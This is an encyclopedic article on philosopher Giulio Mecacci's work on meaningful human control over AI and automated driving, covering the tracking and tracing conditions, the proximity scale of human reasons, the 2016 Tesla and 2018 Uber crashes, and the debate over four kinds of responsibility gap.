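# Giulio Mecacci on meaningful human control and responsibility gaps in AI

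## Who Mecacci is and the theory of control behind the work

Giulio Mecacci is a philosopher of mind and technology at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He mainly studies meaningful human control over artificial intelligence (AI), meaning control that keeps a system aligned with the relevant people's reasons and capacities, so that someone can fairly be held responsible for what the system does. Without such control, there may be a responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes a bad outcome and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

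Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published the theory in 2018 in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, before Mecacci wrote his own papers on it. Mecacci belonged to the Delft team that later applied it to cars, and he has since worked on making it precise enough for engineers and regulators to use.

### From brain devices to automated cars

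Mecacci's earlier papers concern neurotechnology. In 2014 Mecacci and Pim Haselager, a Radboud University professor who studies what AI and brain science mean for society, called for research into the psychological and social effects of deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes surgically implanted in the brain. A reply listed on PhilPeople, a philosophers' directory, supported the call for research but disputed the idea that patients are "maladapted" to their device. In *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (2017), which concerns mental privacy, Mecacci and Haselager proposed judging a brain-reading technology by how accurate, reliable and informative it is, and by whether someone could conceal or enforce its use.

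The Delft project on automated driving ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), by Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it. Other participants included Toyota, DAF Trucks and the Dutch infrastructure ministry, according to *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from SWOV, a road-safety institute that also took part. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worked on the project with Marjan Hagenzieker, Bart van Arem, Simeon Calvert and Daniel Heikoop, in a team of philosophers, engineers and psychologists. Their starting hypothesis, according to TU Delft's project description, *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, was that more automation need not mean less human control, provided people rethink the human role. They planned to study cars that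 a person can also drive by hand, remotely controlled pods, and trucks travelling in convoy.

Mecacci spent much of his time talking to people outside philosophy. TU Delft's *Dissemination*, the project's list of talks, shows that he spoke to an engineering consultancy and the Dutch vehicle authority in 2018, at a training day of the driving-test organisation in 2019, and at a symposium in Osaka in early 2020.

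Mecacci moved from Delft to Radboud roughly between late 2019 and 2021, judging by the addresses on the papers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), published online that November and in the journal's 2020 volume, gives a Delft address. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists Radboud's AI department and its Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. According to Radboud University's staff page, *Dr G. Mecacci (Giulio)*, Mecacci is now associate professor at both and teaches AI ethics and a course in neurophilosophy.

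### Matthias's dilemma

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem that the theory addresses, calling it a "responsibility gap" with learning machines. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Matthias starts from the old and widely shared idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some knowledge of it and some control over it. This causes little trouble with an ordinary program, because a programmer wrote the rules and could have foreseen what they would do. But a learning machine keeps changing as it interacts with other agents and its surroundings. Its makers and users can hardly predict or control what it will do, so they do not meet the conditions for responsibility.

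Society must therefore either accept that no one is responsible for how learning machines behave or stop using them.

The argument depends on how much control learning really removes. If prediction and control become impossible, the dilemma follows. If they only become very difficult, there is room for a third course, which is to work out what kind of control responsibility needs and to build systems that people can control in that way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this course. They accept that responsibility requires control, and deny that a highly autonomous machine must be out of control in the relevant sense. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later argued that Matthias had described only one of four gaps, the one in blame.)

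### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit the phrase to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

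The formula quickly won favour with many governments, unlike the call for a ban on such weapons. Abbink and colleagues suggest this was because it left room for some autonomous functions in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the quarrel over how to define "autonomy". But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of meaningful control from which to derive laws or design rules.

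The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control that was plainly in name only. Suppose a soldier's job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Nothing fires without the soldier, so there is a human "in the loop", but the soldier has no information with which to question the light and can only press or not press. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even someone who acts intentionally, and whose action makes a real difference, may lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the time available or may misjudge what the machine can do.

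They also have a legal reason for wanting more than a human presence. Some forms of liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could name an officer to answer for whatever a weapon does, but if the officer never had the relevant control, a conviction would be unfair, and a court might well refuse to convict.

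### The root in theories of free will

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew their account of control from the philosophy of free will. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible only if their choices escape ordinary causes. On that view, handing a decision to a machine would seem to end human responsibility for it. Sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible, which makes it pointless to ask whether humans remain responsible for a machine's decisions. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if every action has causes, as long as they have the right sort of rational control. The theory requires the compatibilist position, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they are taking no side in the general debate.

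They borrow from the compatibilist account that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza say that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, and they set two conditions.

The first is reasons-responsiveness. The process that leads to the action must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, across a good range of circumstances. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help, and knows that helping would be right, but finds it extremely hard to go out. The person with agoraphobia is excused because the process that produces their behaviour barely responds to reasons.

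The second condition is ownership, which means that the agent has taken responsibility for the process. Agents do this by seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, and so cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well but lacks ownership, because somebody else implanted the process.

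Fischer and Ravizza were writing about what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, citing philosophers who hold that the mind extends into tools and surroundings. When the process is inside one person, only that person's reasons count, and that person can own the process. But a weapon or a car has designers, owners, operators and regulators who may want different things, so both conditions had to change.

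### Tracking

The theory turns reasons-responsiveness into a condition called tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The word comes from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge, which dealt with beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose you watch a Wimbledon final on television, see Federer about to win, and switch off, convinced that he is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

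Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the facts in situations that did not arise as well as in the one that did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a system that tells a soldier whether children are present at a target:

- if there were no children, the system would not report any;
- if there were children, the system would report them.

A system can perform well and still fail this test. They cite an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The test doesn't require a perfect record. Probabilistic systems can pass, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

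The condition requires the system to follow people's moral reasons as well as the facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Whether it follows them can depend on what the people know. For example, a fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high still tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

The tracking condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, meaning the device together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure around it. The device does not need moral understanding. Designers can sometimes satisfy the condition by changing the road instead of the car. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives in a lane without them.

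### Tracing

Ownership becomes tracing, the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Philosophers already used the word for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still hold the driver responsible because responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

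When a machine is complex, responsibility for an accident can lie with people other than its operator. Modern airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions, and in a split-second emergency pilots defer to these systems by default. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a crash even if it was unavoidable by the time it happened. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. It also follows that designers have a duty to give users a system they can realistically inspect.

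The 2018 wording requires one person who is in a position to understand both the system's capabilities and that others may legitimately react to that person's role in what it does. The 2021 version by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also requires that the person have the capacity to live up to the role. In both versions, the same person must meet all the conditions. If a car's designers know its weaknesses but feel no obligation to prevent accidents, while its drivers feel the obligation but lack the skill, others could not fairly blame any of them, even though each ingredient of responsibility is present in someone.

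Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary conditions, but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. Strictly, then, failing either condition shows that control is missing, but meeting both does not prove that it is present, although some of their examples treat the two conditions as a complete test. They also acknowledge that control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows it. The commander can therefore be held responsible for the attack.

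The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that to be settled case by case, and accept that people who disagree about the norms will disagree about whether a system is under control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took up this problem in 2019.

### Who contributed what

According to the contribution statement in the 2018 paper, van den Hoven first conceived the tracking and tracing approach and wrote the part on tracking, while Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing. Mecacci did not originate the approach, but he appears in the acknowledgements among the people who commented on drafts.

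Mecacci is first author and Santoni de Sio second on the 2019–20 paper, which orders human reasons by how closely they bear on a machine's behaviour. According to the contribution statement for the 2021 paper on the four gaps, Santoni de Sio outlined the main concept and led the writing, and both developed the ideas and revised the text.

### The Research Handbook and recent work

The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* appeared in 2024. TU Delft lists six editors: van den Hoven, David Abbink, Santoni de Sio, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Daniele Amoroso and Mecacci. All six also wrote the introduction. The book has parts on philosophy, law and engineering, and a fourth that combines these fields. Its cases come from transport, decision-support software, medicine and care, and the military. Haselager and Mecacci wrote a chapter on people who rely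 too heavily on decision-support systems and how the surrounding organisation might counter this.

In the introduction, Abbink and colleagues say that the book does not aim to unify the debate or defend one notion of meaningful human control, and that the phrase's precise meaning is still an open question. This is a concession, since the group includes both founders of the 2018 theory. They do set one limit, which they take from the law. Nobody may declare a person "in control" simply to have someone to hold accountable, so there has to be an independent test of control. They also warn against overrating control, because a machine that needs less of it can be safer. For example, a self-driving car avoids the risk of drunk driving.

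Mecacci now has a research group at Radboud University named after the concept. Its page, *Meaningful Human Control of AI*, lists a question about how AI and neurotechnology affect moral agency, which joins Mecacci's two interests, and another about how to secure "social, democratic control over AI". The second question is much broader than finding one person responsible for each machine.

Other philosophers have extended the theory to new fields. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, applies it to clinical practice. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) uses it to examine when a person working with generative AI counts as an author. It draws on Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's argument, also from 2026, that users can take part in a process and still lack meaningful control over it if the system admits only the preferences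 its model can recognise and excludes their other experiences and values.

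## Which human reasons a machine should respond to

An engineer cannot build a system that tracks the relevant human reasons until someone says which reasons those are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this problem for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or an automated system can drive. They worried that designers with only a vague idea of relevance would make arbitrary choices. They also turned the 2018 conditions into criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

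### Michon's three levels of control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from a model that traffic engineers already used. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three tasks: strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, turning) and operational control (steering, braking). Each level constrains the one below it. In their paraphrase, an agent controls a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations.

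The model fits partly automated cars well, since the software can take over the lower levels while the driver keeps the strategic one. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think its standard for control is too low. People can count as in control under it when they have only named a destination and have no idea how the car will get there. The model also applies to software as easily as to people, although only people can be held responsible. It mostly concerns the individual driver and leaves out the designers and lawmakers who also shape what a car does.

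### From intentions to norms

They turned to the philosophy of action for a wider model. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. Intentions can therefore lie at different distances from an action. Anscombe also thought that we need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of what people do, and can leave its causes to physical explanation.

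Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future usually belong to larger plans, which coordinate a person's activities over time and which people don't readily reconsider. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present "proximal" and those for later "distal". Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons for action too, because they organise more immediate intentions much as plans do.

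Many of these reasons can explain the same act. Suppose a car steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these wishes explains the turn. Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect", because an explanation can include more reasons or fewer.

### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this ordering to relate human reasons to a machine's behaviour. Their proximity scale runs from the intention to brake or steer, through plans such as driving home, to norms and values. The scale is continuous, and any division into classes is only for convenience.

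Time and complexity determine a reason's place on the scale. Distal reasons are usually further from the behaviour in time, and they are made up of simpler reasons. Driving home, for example, consists of turns, lane changes and changes of speed, and the plan to drive home affects the car only through them. People often hold a distal reason without the proximal ones, as train passengers do when they care about arriving but have no view on the train's speed.

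A reason is proximal or distal only relative to other reasons. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars has a very proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, because the delay affects every reason equally and leaves their order unchanged. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give no rule for cases in which time and complexity conflict, such as a plan to buy milk tomorrow, which is remote in time but simple.

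The scale also links different kinds of reasons to different people. Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons, while governments express distal ones through law. The intentions of designers and policy-makers affect the car through its software, roads, signs and traffic lights. An engineer can therefore ask who controls a given behaviour, or who could control it if the system were different.

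### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, struck a lorry that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded well to its driver's proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to respond to his more general intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry or that he was unready to step in. They call this a control gap. The driver had stopped carrying out his general intention himself, and the car was not built to do it for him reliably.

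According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car had a fallback for an unresponsive driver. If the driver ignored the whole series of warnings, the car would brake to a halt in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. This complicates Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that the car could not adopt another strategy, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane, when its driver stopped responding.

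The fallback never activated because touching the steering wheel restarted the series of warnings. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It showed him seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime, but never reached the second, louder chime. The designers had used pressure on the wheel to measure attention, which it did poorly.

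The NTSB's data also show failures further along the scale. The driver's last action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit, and the car accepted the setting. Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for roads with controlled entry and exit, but the software allowed it on this road, which was not one. So the car also failed to respond to the state's reasons and to those its maker had stated. The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, as the probable cause, and the design of the automation as a contributing factor.

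Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control. To reliably serve the wish to arrive safely, a car would need better sensors and a better way of telling whether its driver was alert. The conclusion holds only if the added automation makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons. Autopilot also added automation to the car, but the driver relied on it too much.

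### Two rules, and the stories of Lucy and John

To show how an engineer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that pass the first rule, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy is driving home in thick fog. She distrusts technology and steers by hand. No more distal reason conflicts with her intention to steer, so it passes the first rule, and the car follows her steering because that intention is the most proximal reason available. Then a wrecked car appears in her lane. She hasn't seen it and would drive straight on, which now conflicts with her plan to get home safely. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves round the wreck. If the law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car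 would have prevented her from steering from the start.

John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and wants to go home. When the car slows, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, places an emergency call and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. The first rule overrides John's plan to go home as well as his intention to accelerate, because both conflict with the legal duty to rescue, which lies further out on the scale than either.

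Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars like John's. The two rules put safety and social norms ahead of individual freedom, and a different algorithm could give priority to some proximal reasons.

### A conflict between two distal reasons

In both stories, one of the conflicting reasons is clearly more distant than the other. A different kind of case, not in the paper, is a driver taking a passenger with a heart attack to hospital on an empty road at night. The limit is 50 km/h, and the driver presses the accelerator to go at 80. The speed limit is a law, as is the duty to rescue that stopped John.

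The first rule blocks the driver's intention to speed up, because it conflicts with the limit. What the car should do next depends on which law is more distal:

- If the duty to rescue is more distal, the first rule blocks the speed limit as well. Only the duty is left, and the car should speed up for the sake of the duty, although it has just refused the same request from the driver's foot.
- If the speed limit is more distal, the car stays at 50.
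- If they are equally distal, both pass the first rule, and the second cannot choose between them.

Time and complexity don't show which of these is right. Even if they did, a reason's distance from an action does not measure the reason's importance. A government could write an exception for emergencies into the speed limit, but then the government would have settled the conflict without using the scale.

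In one real case, the distal reason arguably should be overridden. A Tesla was filmed staying behind a cyclist for a long time because double solid lines forbade it to cross into the empty opposite lane. The two rules would keep the car there, but Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE-Drive* that a clear majority of experts on automated vehicles would overtake despite the ban, for the sake of efficiency and the cyclist's comfort.

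Some engineers now use weights instead of the strict order in the two rules. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues score each path a car might take by how well it fits the reasons of each person involved. Designers still have to choose how much weight each person gets, though a "balance function" discourages them from leaving anyone out. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a system that makes a car replan when it strays too far from human reasons, but leaves the weighing of conflicting reasons to future work.

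Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that it is a normative question which reasons a system should track, and that reasonable people and policy-makers may disagree about it. This is a fair answer to the hospital and cyclist cases, since a policy-maker can rank the reasons differently. However, they wanted an objective framework for identifying and prioritising reasons, and the scale only helps to identify them, while whoever chooses the rules sets the priorities.

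### Whether machines can recognise reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves raise the objection that a machine must understand what reasons mean to detect a conflict between them, and that this might be out of reach for some time. They reply that tracking is a requirement on the whole socio-technical system, so people within it can do some of the recognising, and designers can build in some reasons beforehand.

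That works for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, but less well for Lucy and John, whose cars have to detect a conflict within seconds and without input from anyone else.

Machines have also improved since 2019. In the *CARE-Drive* experiments, Suryana and colleagues used the cyclist scene to test three versions of GPT-4.1, which takes in both images and text. They asked each version whether the car should overtake, with and without a statement of 13 kinds of human reason, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness, and ran each set-up 30 times. Then they varied how long the car had been waiting, the time before an oncoming car would arrive, and whether another car was behind it. This is close to the 2018 test for tracking, which is whether behaviour would change if the reasons did.

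The stated reasons significantly changed the models' decisions and brought them closer to the experts' advice, although the models responded more to some circumstances than to others. The agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had first picked the model and prompt that agreed with the experts most often. They also supplied all 13 reasons or none, so the experiment cannot show which reasons made the difference. The instructions already put avoiding physical harm first, so people had set the top priority. Still, newer models were available at the time, and the objection that machines cannot respond to stated reasons at all no longer holds. Calling priorities a normative choice does not settle how dependably machines respond to those reasons, which is an empirical question.

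### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at Delft, objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that the proximity scale lists intentions and plans, which are not strictly reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds occur at every distance on the scale, so a distal reason is not necessarily a good one.

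Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it concerns them. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons all the time but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, which is why we say the addict lacks control. Veluwenkamp would keep the scale but place normative reasons on it.

This leads to a harder problem. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they belong to a particular person: I should visit this woman because she is my mother. Others are agent-neutral: I should visit her because it would create happiness, which is a reason for anyone. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are of the neutral kind. Veluwenkamp's argument then runs as follows:

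1. A theory of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. Tracking is supposed to play an important part in this, by showing whose reasons the system follows.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are also the designer's, so tracking cannot single anyone out.

The theory therefore conflicts with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral. This is awkward because the theory is meant for engineers and regulators, who may well hold such views.

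Veluwenkamp offers three responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are neutral, and so accept that many consequentialists will disagree with them. They can let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to tracing, which is the option Veluwenkamp finds most plausible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would then have to give up one of the uses they claim for the scale, which is to show which people are in control and to what extent.

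Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that a system should track normative reasons alone. A car may rightly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells the car to drive to a casino, where the addict plans to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. The admission about priorities does help here, because a policy-maker could rule that cars must not judge their passengers' destinations.

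A policy-maker's ranking doesn't answer the argument about neutral reasons, because these belong to everyone however they are ranked. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to answer it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* by tying reasons to roles. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students. It has followed the proximal reasons and missed a distal one, her duty as a supervisor. That duty is hers because of her role, even if it ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases in which someone holds such a role. Their answer also seems to rely mostly on the role to identify the responsible person, which brings it close to Veluwenkamp's third option.

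### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski himself objects that reasons often fail to single out one best action. In an example he borrows from Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. More information might not help, because the reasons themselves may leave the choice open.

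Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale hides such cases. To give every reason a "proximity value", designers would have to invent a common unit where none exists. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, and he thinks it absurd to calculate the one correct response.

This criticism is partly unfair to the 2020 paper, which says that proximity is not an absolute value and shows only where reasons stand relative to one another. One can order reasons without a unit of measurement. But the two rules use that order to settle conflicts, so they can give a definite answer even when the reasons don't support one.

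Tracing also becomes harder, especially when a machine advises a person. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, when the reasons would have supported patient B just as well. The doctor who follows the advice has to be able to explain it. If the system gives only A's age as its reason, she knows one point in A's favour but not why it outweighed everything in B's favour. She may also hesitate to challenge a recommendation that looks reasonable, in which case the decision is hardly her own.

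Kozlovski suggests several remedies but leaves their development to later research. A system could detect open cases and hand them to a person, though the system would be of little use if such cases are common. Designers could adopt a more precise version of the standard, chosen arbitrarily from the acceptable ones. Or they could draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can create a new reason for one of the options by committing themselves to it.

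Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's admission can answer about half of this objection. A hospital may decide that the younger patient gets the organ whenever the other reasons leave the choice open, and a system can follow that rule. The doctor can then truthfully say that either choice was acceptable and that this one followed the hospital's rule. She still cannot say that A had the better claim, and whoever wrote the rule now has to answer for it as well.

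## Four kinds of responsibility gap and the dispute over them

A doctor who cannot say why patient A got the organ rather than patient B may not deserve blame, but she still owes both patients an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap conflate such problems. Matthias was writing about blame, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility that AI can weaken. They argue that a remedy for one may not fix the others.

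### The four gaps

Culpability is blameworthiness for a wrong, and it requires intention, knowledge or control. Automated driving can create a gap in culpability. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems and a third provides the machine learning, which uses data from many other drivers. Separate public agencies set standards for the car, regulate traffic and license the driver. The software may also keep changing as new data arrive. Such a car might cause an avoidable crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented, so everyone involved would have a legitimate excuse.

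Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this gap matters partly because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and partly because victims are less likely to receive compensation. It also leaves people who are angry about a death with nobody to blame, and they may come to feel helpless or look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. It covers everyday questions, such as why you were late, as well as professional ones. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis and can't explain the result to her patient, because even the system's designers can't fully follow how it distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. Trade secrets can also prevent an explanation, as can a chain of decisions so long that nobody knows whose reasoning settled the matter. People try to avoid blame,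 but they have good reason to want accountability, because explaining ourselves to one another builds trust and people who expect to be asked for their reasons tend to think harder about what they do.

Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum, which can question and judge them. Welfare offices used to rely on case managers who met citizens and had considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Many of them work for private companies, and the public rarely sees what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes US states where contractors could not or would not explain the mistakes of their benefits systems. This loss of accountability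 removes a check on abuses of power and a way for the agency to learn from its failures.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A gap arises when people do not see that they have this duty or are unable to fulfil it. A manager at an IT company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. Soldiers with a new weapon may know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure from above. Engineers are especially prone to this gap because it is often unclear whether they should act as scientists, technicians or business people.

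The word "gap" covers two different situations in this scheme. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In the other three, the doctor, the agency and the manager still have their duties but cannot or do not fulfil them. An argument that there is always someone to blame, or that blame is unnecessary, therefore does not solve those three problems.

### Gaps without learning machines

Matthias traced the responsibility gap to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies and companies had long produced such gaps through what political theorists call the "problem of many hands". A large organisation can do harm through many small contributions, none serious enough to make anyone blameworthy. Suppose several public agencies pass a citizen's record between them, each adding something, and the combined record is wrong. The citizen may never find out whom to complain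 to, even if all the software is simple and follows fixed rules.

On this view, AI makes an old problem worse because it adds contributors and, with machine learning, makes the outcome harder to foresee. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further, arguing that the gap attributed to new AI systems is only the problem of many hands and of collective agency. *Find the Gap* (2024) similarly argues that individuals routinely act without full knowledge or control and still hold one another responsible, so a lack of either cannot be what is special about AI.

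Both arguments count against Matthias more than against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who never claimed that the gaps were wholly new. If the problem lies largely in how organisations divide up work, the case for applying tracking and tracing to the whole socio-technical system is stronger.

### Fatalism and deflationism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist because he thought society had to give up either learning machines or responsibility for them. They also count Robert Sparrow as a fatalist, since he made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. They reply that fatalists consider only blame and only learning machines, and overlook the possibility of designing systems for a better kind of control. Their point about design depends on how good their theory of control is.

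Deflationists think the gap is neither new nor a problem. Some argue that if automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, we shouldn't worry much about who is to blame for the remaining deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this neglects individual rights and the question of who bears the risks.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a more careful version in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided that it lowers the total risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and its makers keep failures as rare as technologically feasible.

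The comparison depends on knowing what reasonable precautions are, which lawyers were still debating for AI when Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote. Legal liability often depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, or on whether a manufacturer had exclusive control of a product, and neither test fits a system whose behaviour emerges from data and from the work of several companies. Simpson and Müller therefore assume what is in dispute, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call "close to question-begging".

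They also dislike the standard of technological feasibility, because it invites engineers to decide how much safety is enough. In negligence cases, courts once relied on doctors' own opinion of what counted as acceptable practice, but they have been moving away from this because a profession may be biased or protect its own interests.

These replies show that a standard of care is missing, but not that nobody can set one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. If a well-informed public debate produced a standard for automated cars, they would have much less reason to disagree with Simpson and Müller, at least about blame.

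### Technical and legal solutionism

"Solutionism" is the belief that a new technique or a new law can solve a social and political problem by itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's technical example is explainable AI, which lets users study and understand how a system's inputs lead to its outputs. They argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps.

An explanation is not sufficient because it may come only after the accident, take a long time to work out and make sense only to a few specialists. It would not have helped anyone foresee the accident. Nor does it identify what each of the many people involved contributed, or make people aware of their obligations and able to meet them.

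To show that explainability is not necessary, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain its behaviour. We can blame the manager for that decision without being able to explain what the car did. The argument works well for blame but less well for the doctor, whose patient wants to know the reasons for the diagnosis. She can't give them by admitting that she knew the system was opaque. Later in the paper, they say that she must be able to understand the system she uses, which comes close to requiring some form of explainability in her case.

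Their legal examples are compensation schemes that don't require anyone to be at fault, and proposals to give machines "electronic personhood". These may settle who pays, but they don't establish who was responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Liability law also requires proof of harm, so it misses people whose reckless risks happen to cause none. And a rich company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept such laws but want them combined with better ways of making people explain themselves and take precautions.

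### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode ran over and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. A safety operator was on board and could have intervened. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the law treated her as the person in control because the car would have responded to her, and considered her negligent. (The news report they cite, from 2020, was about a criminal charge and not a conviction.)

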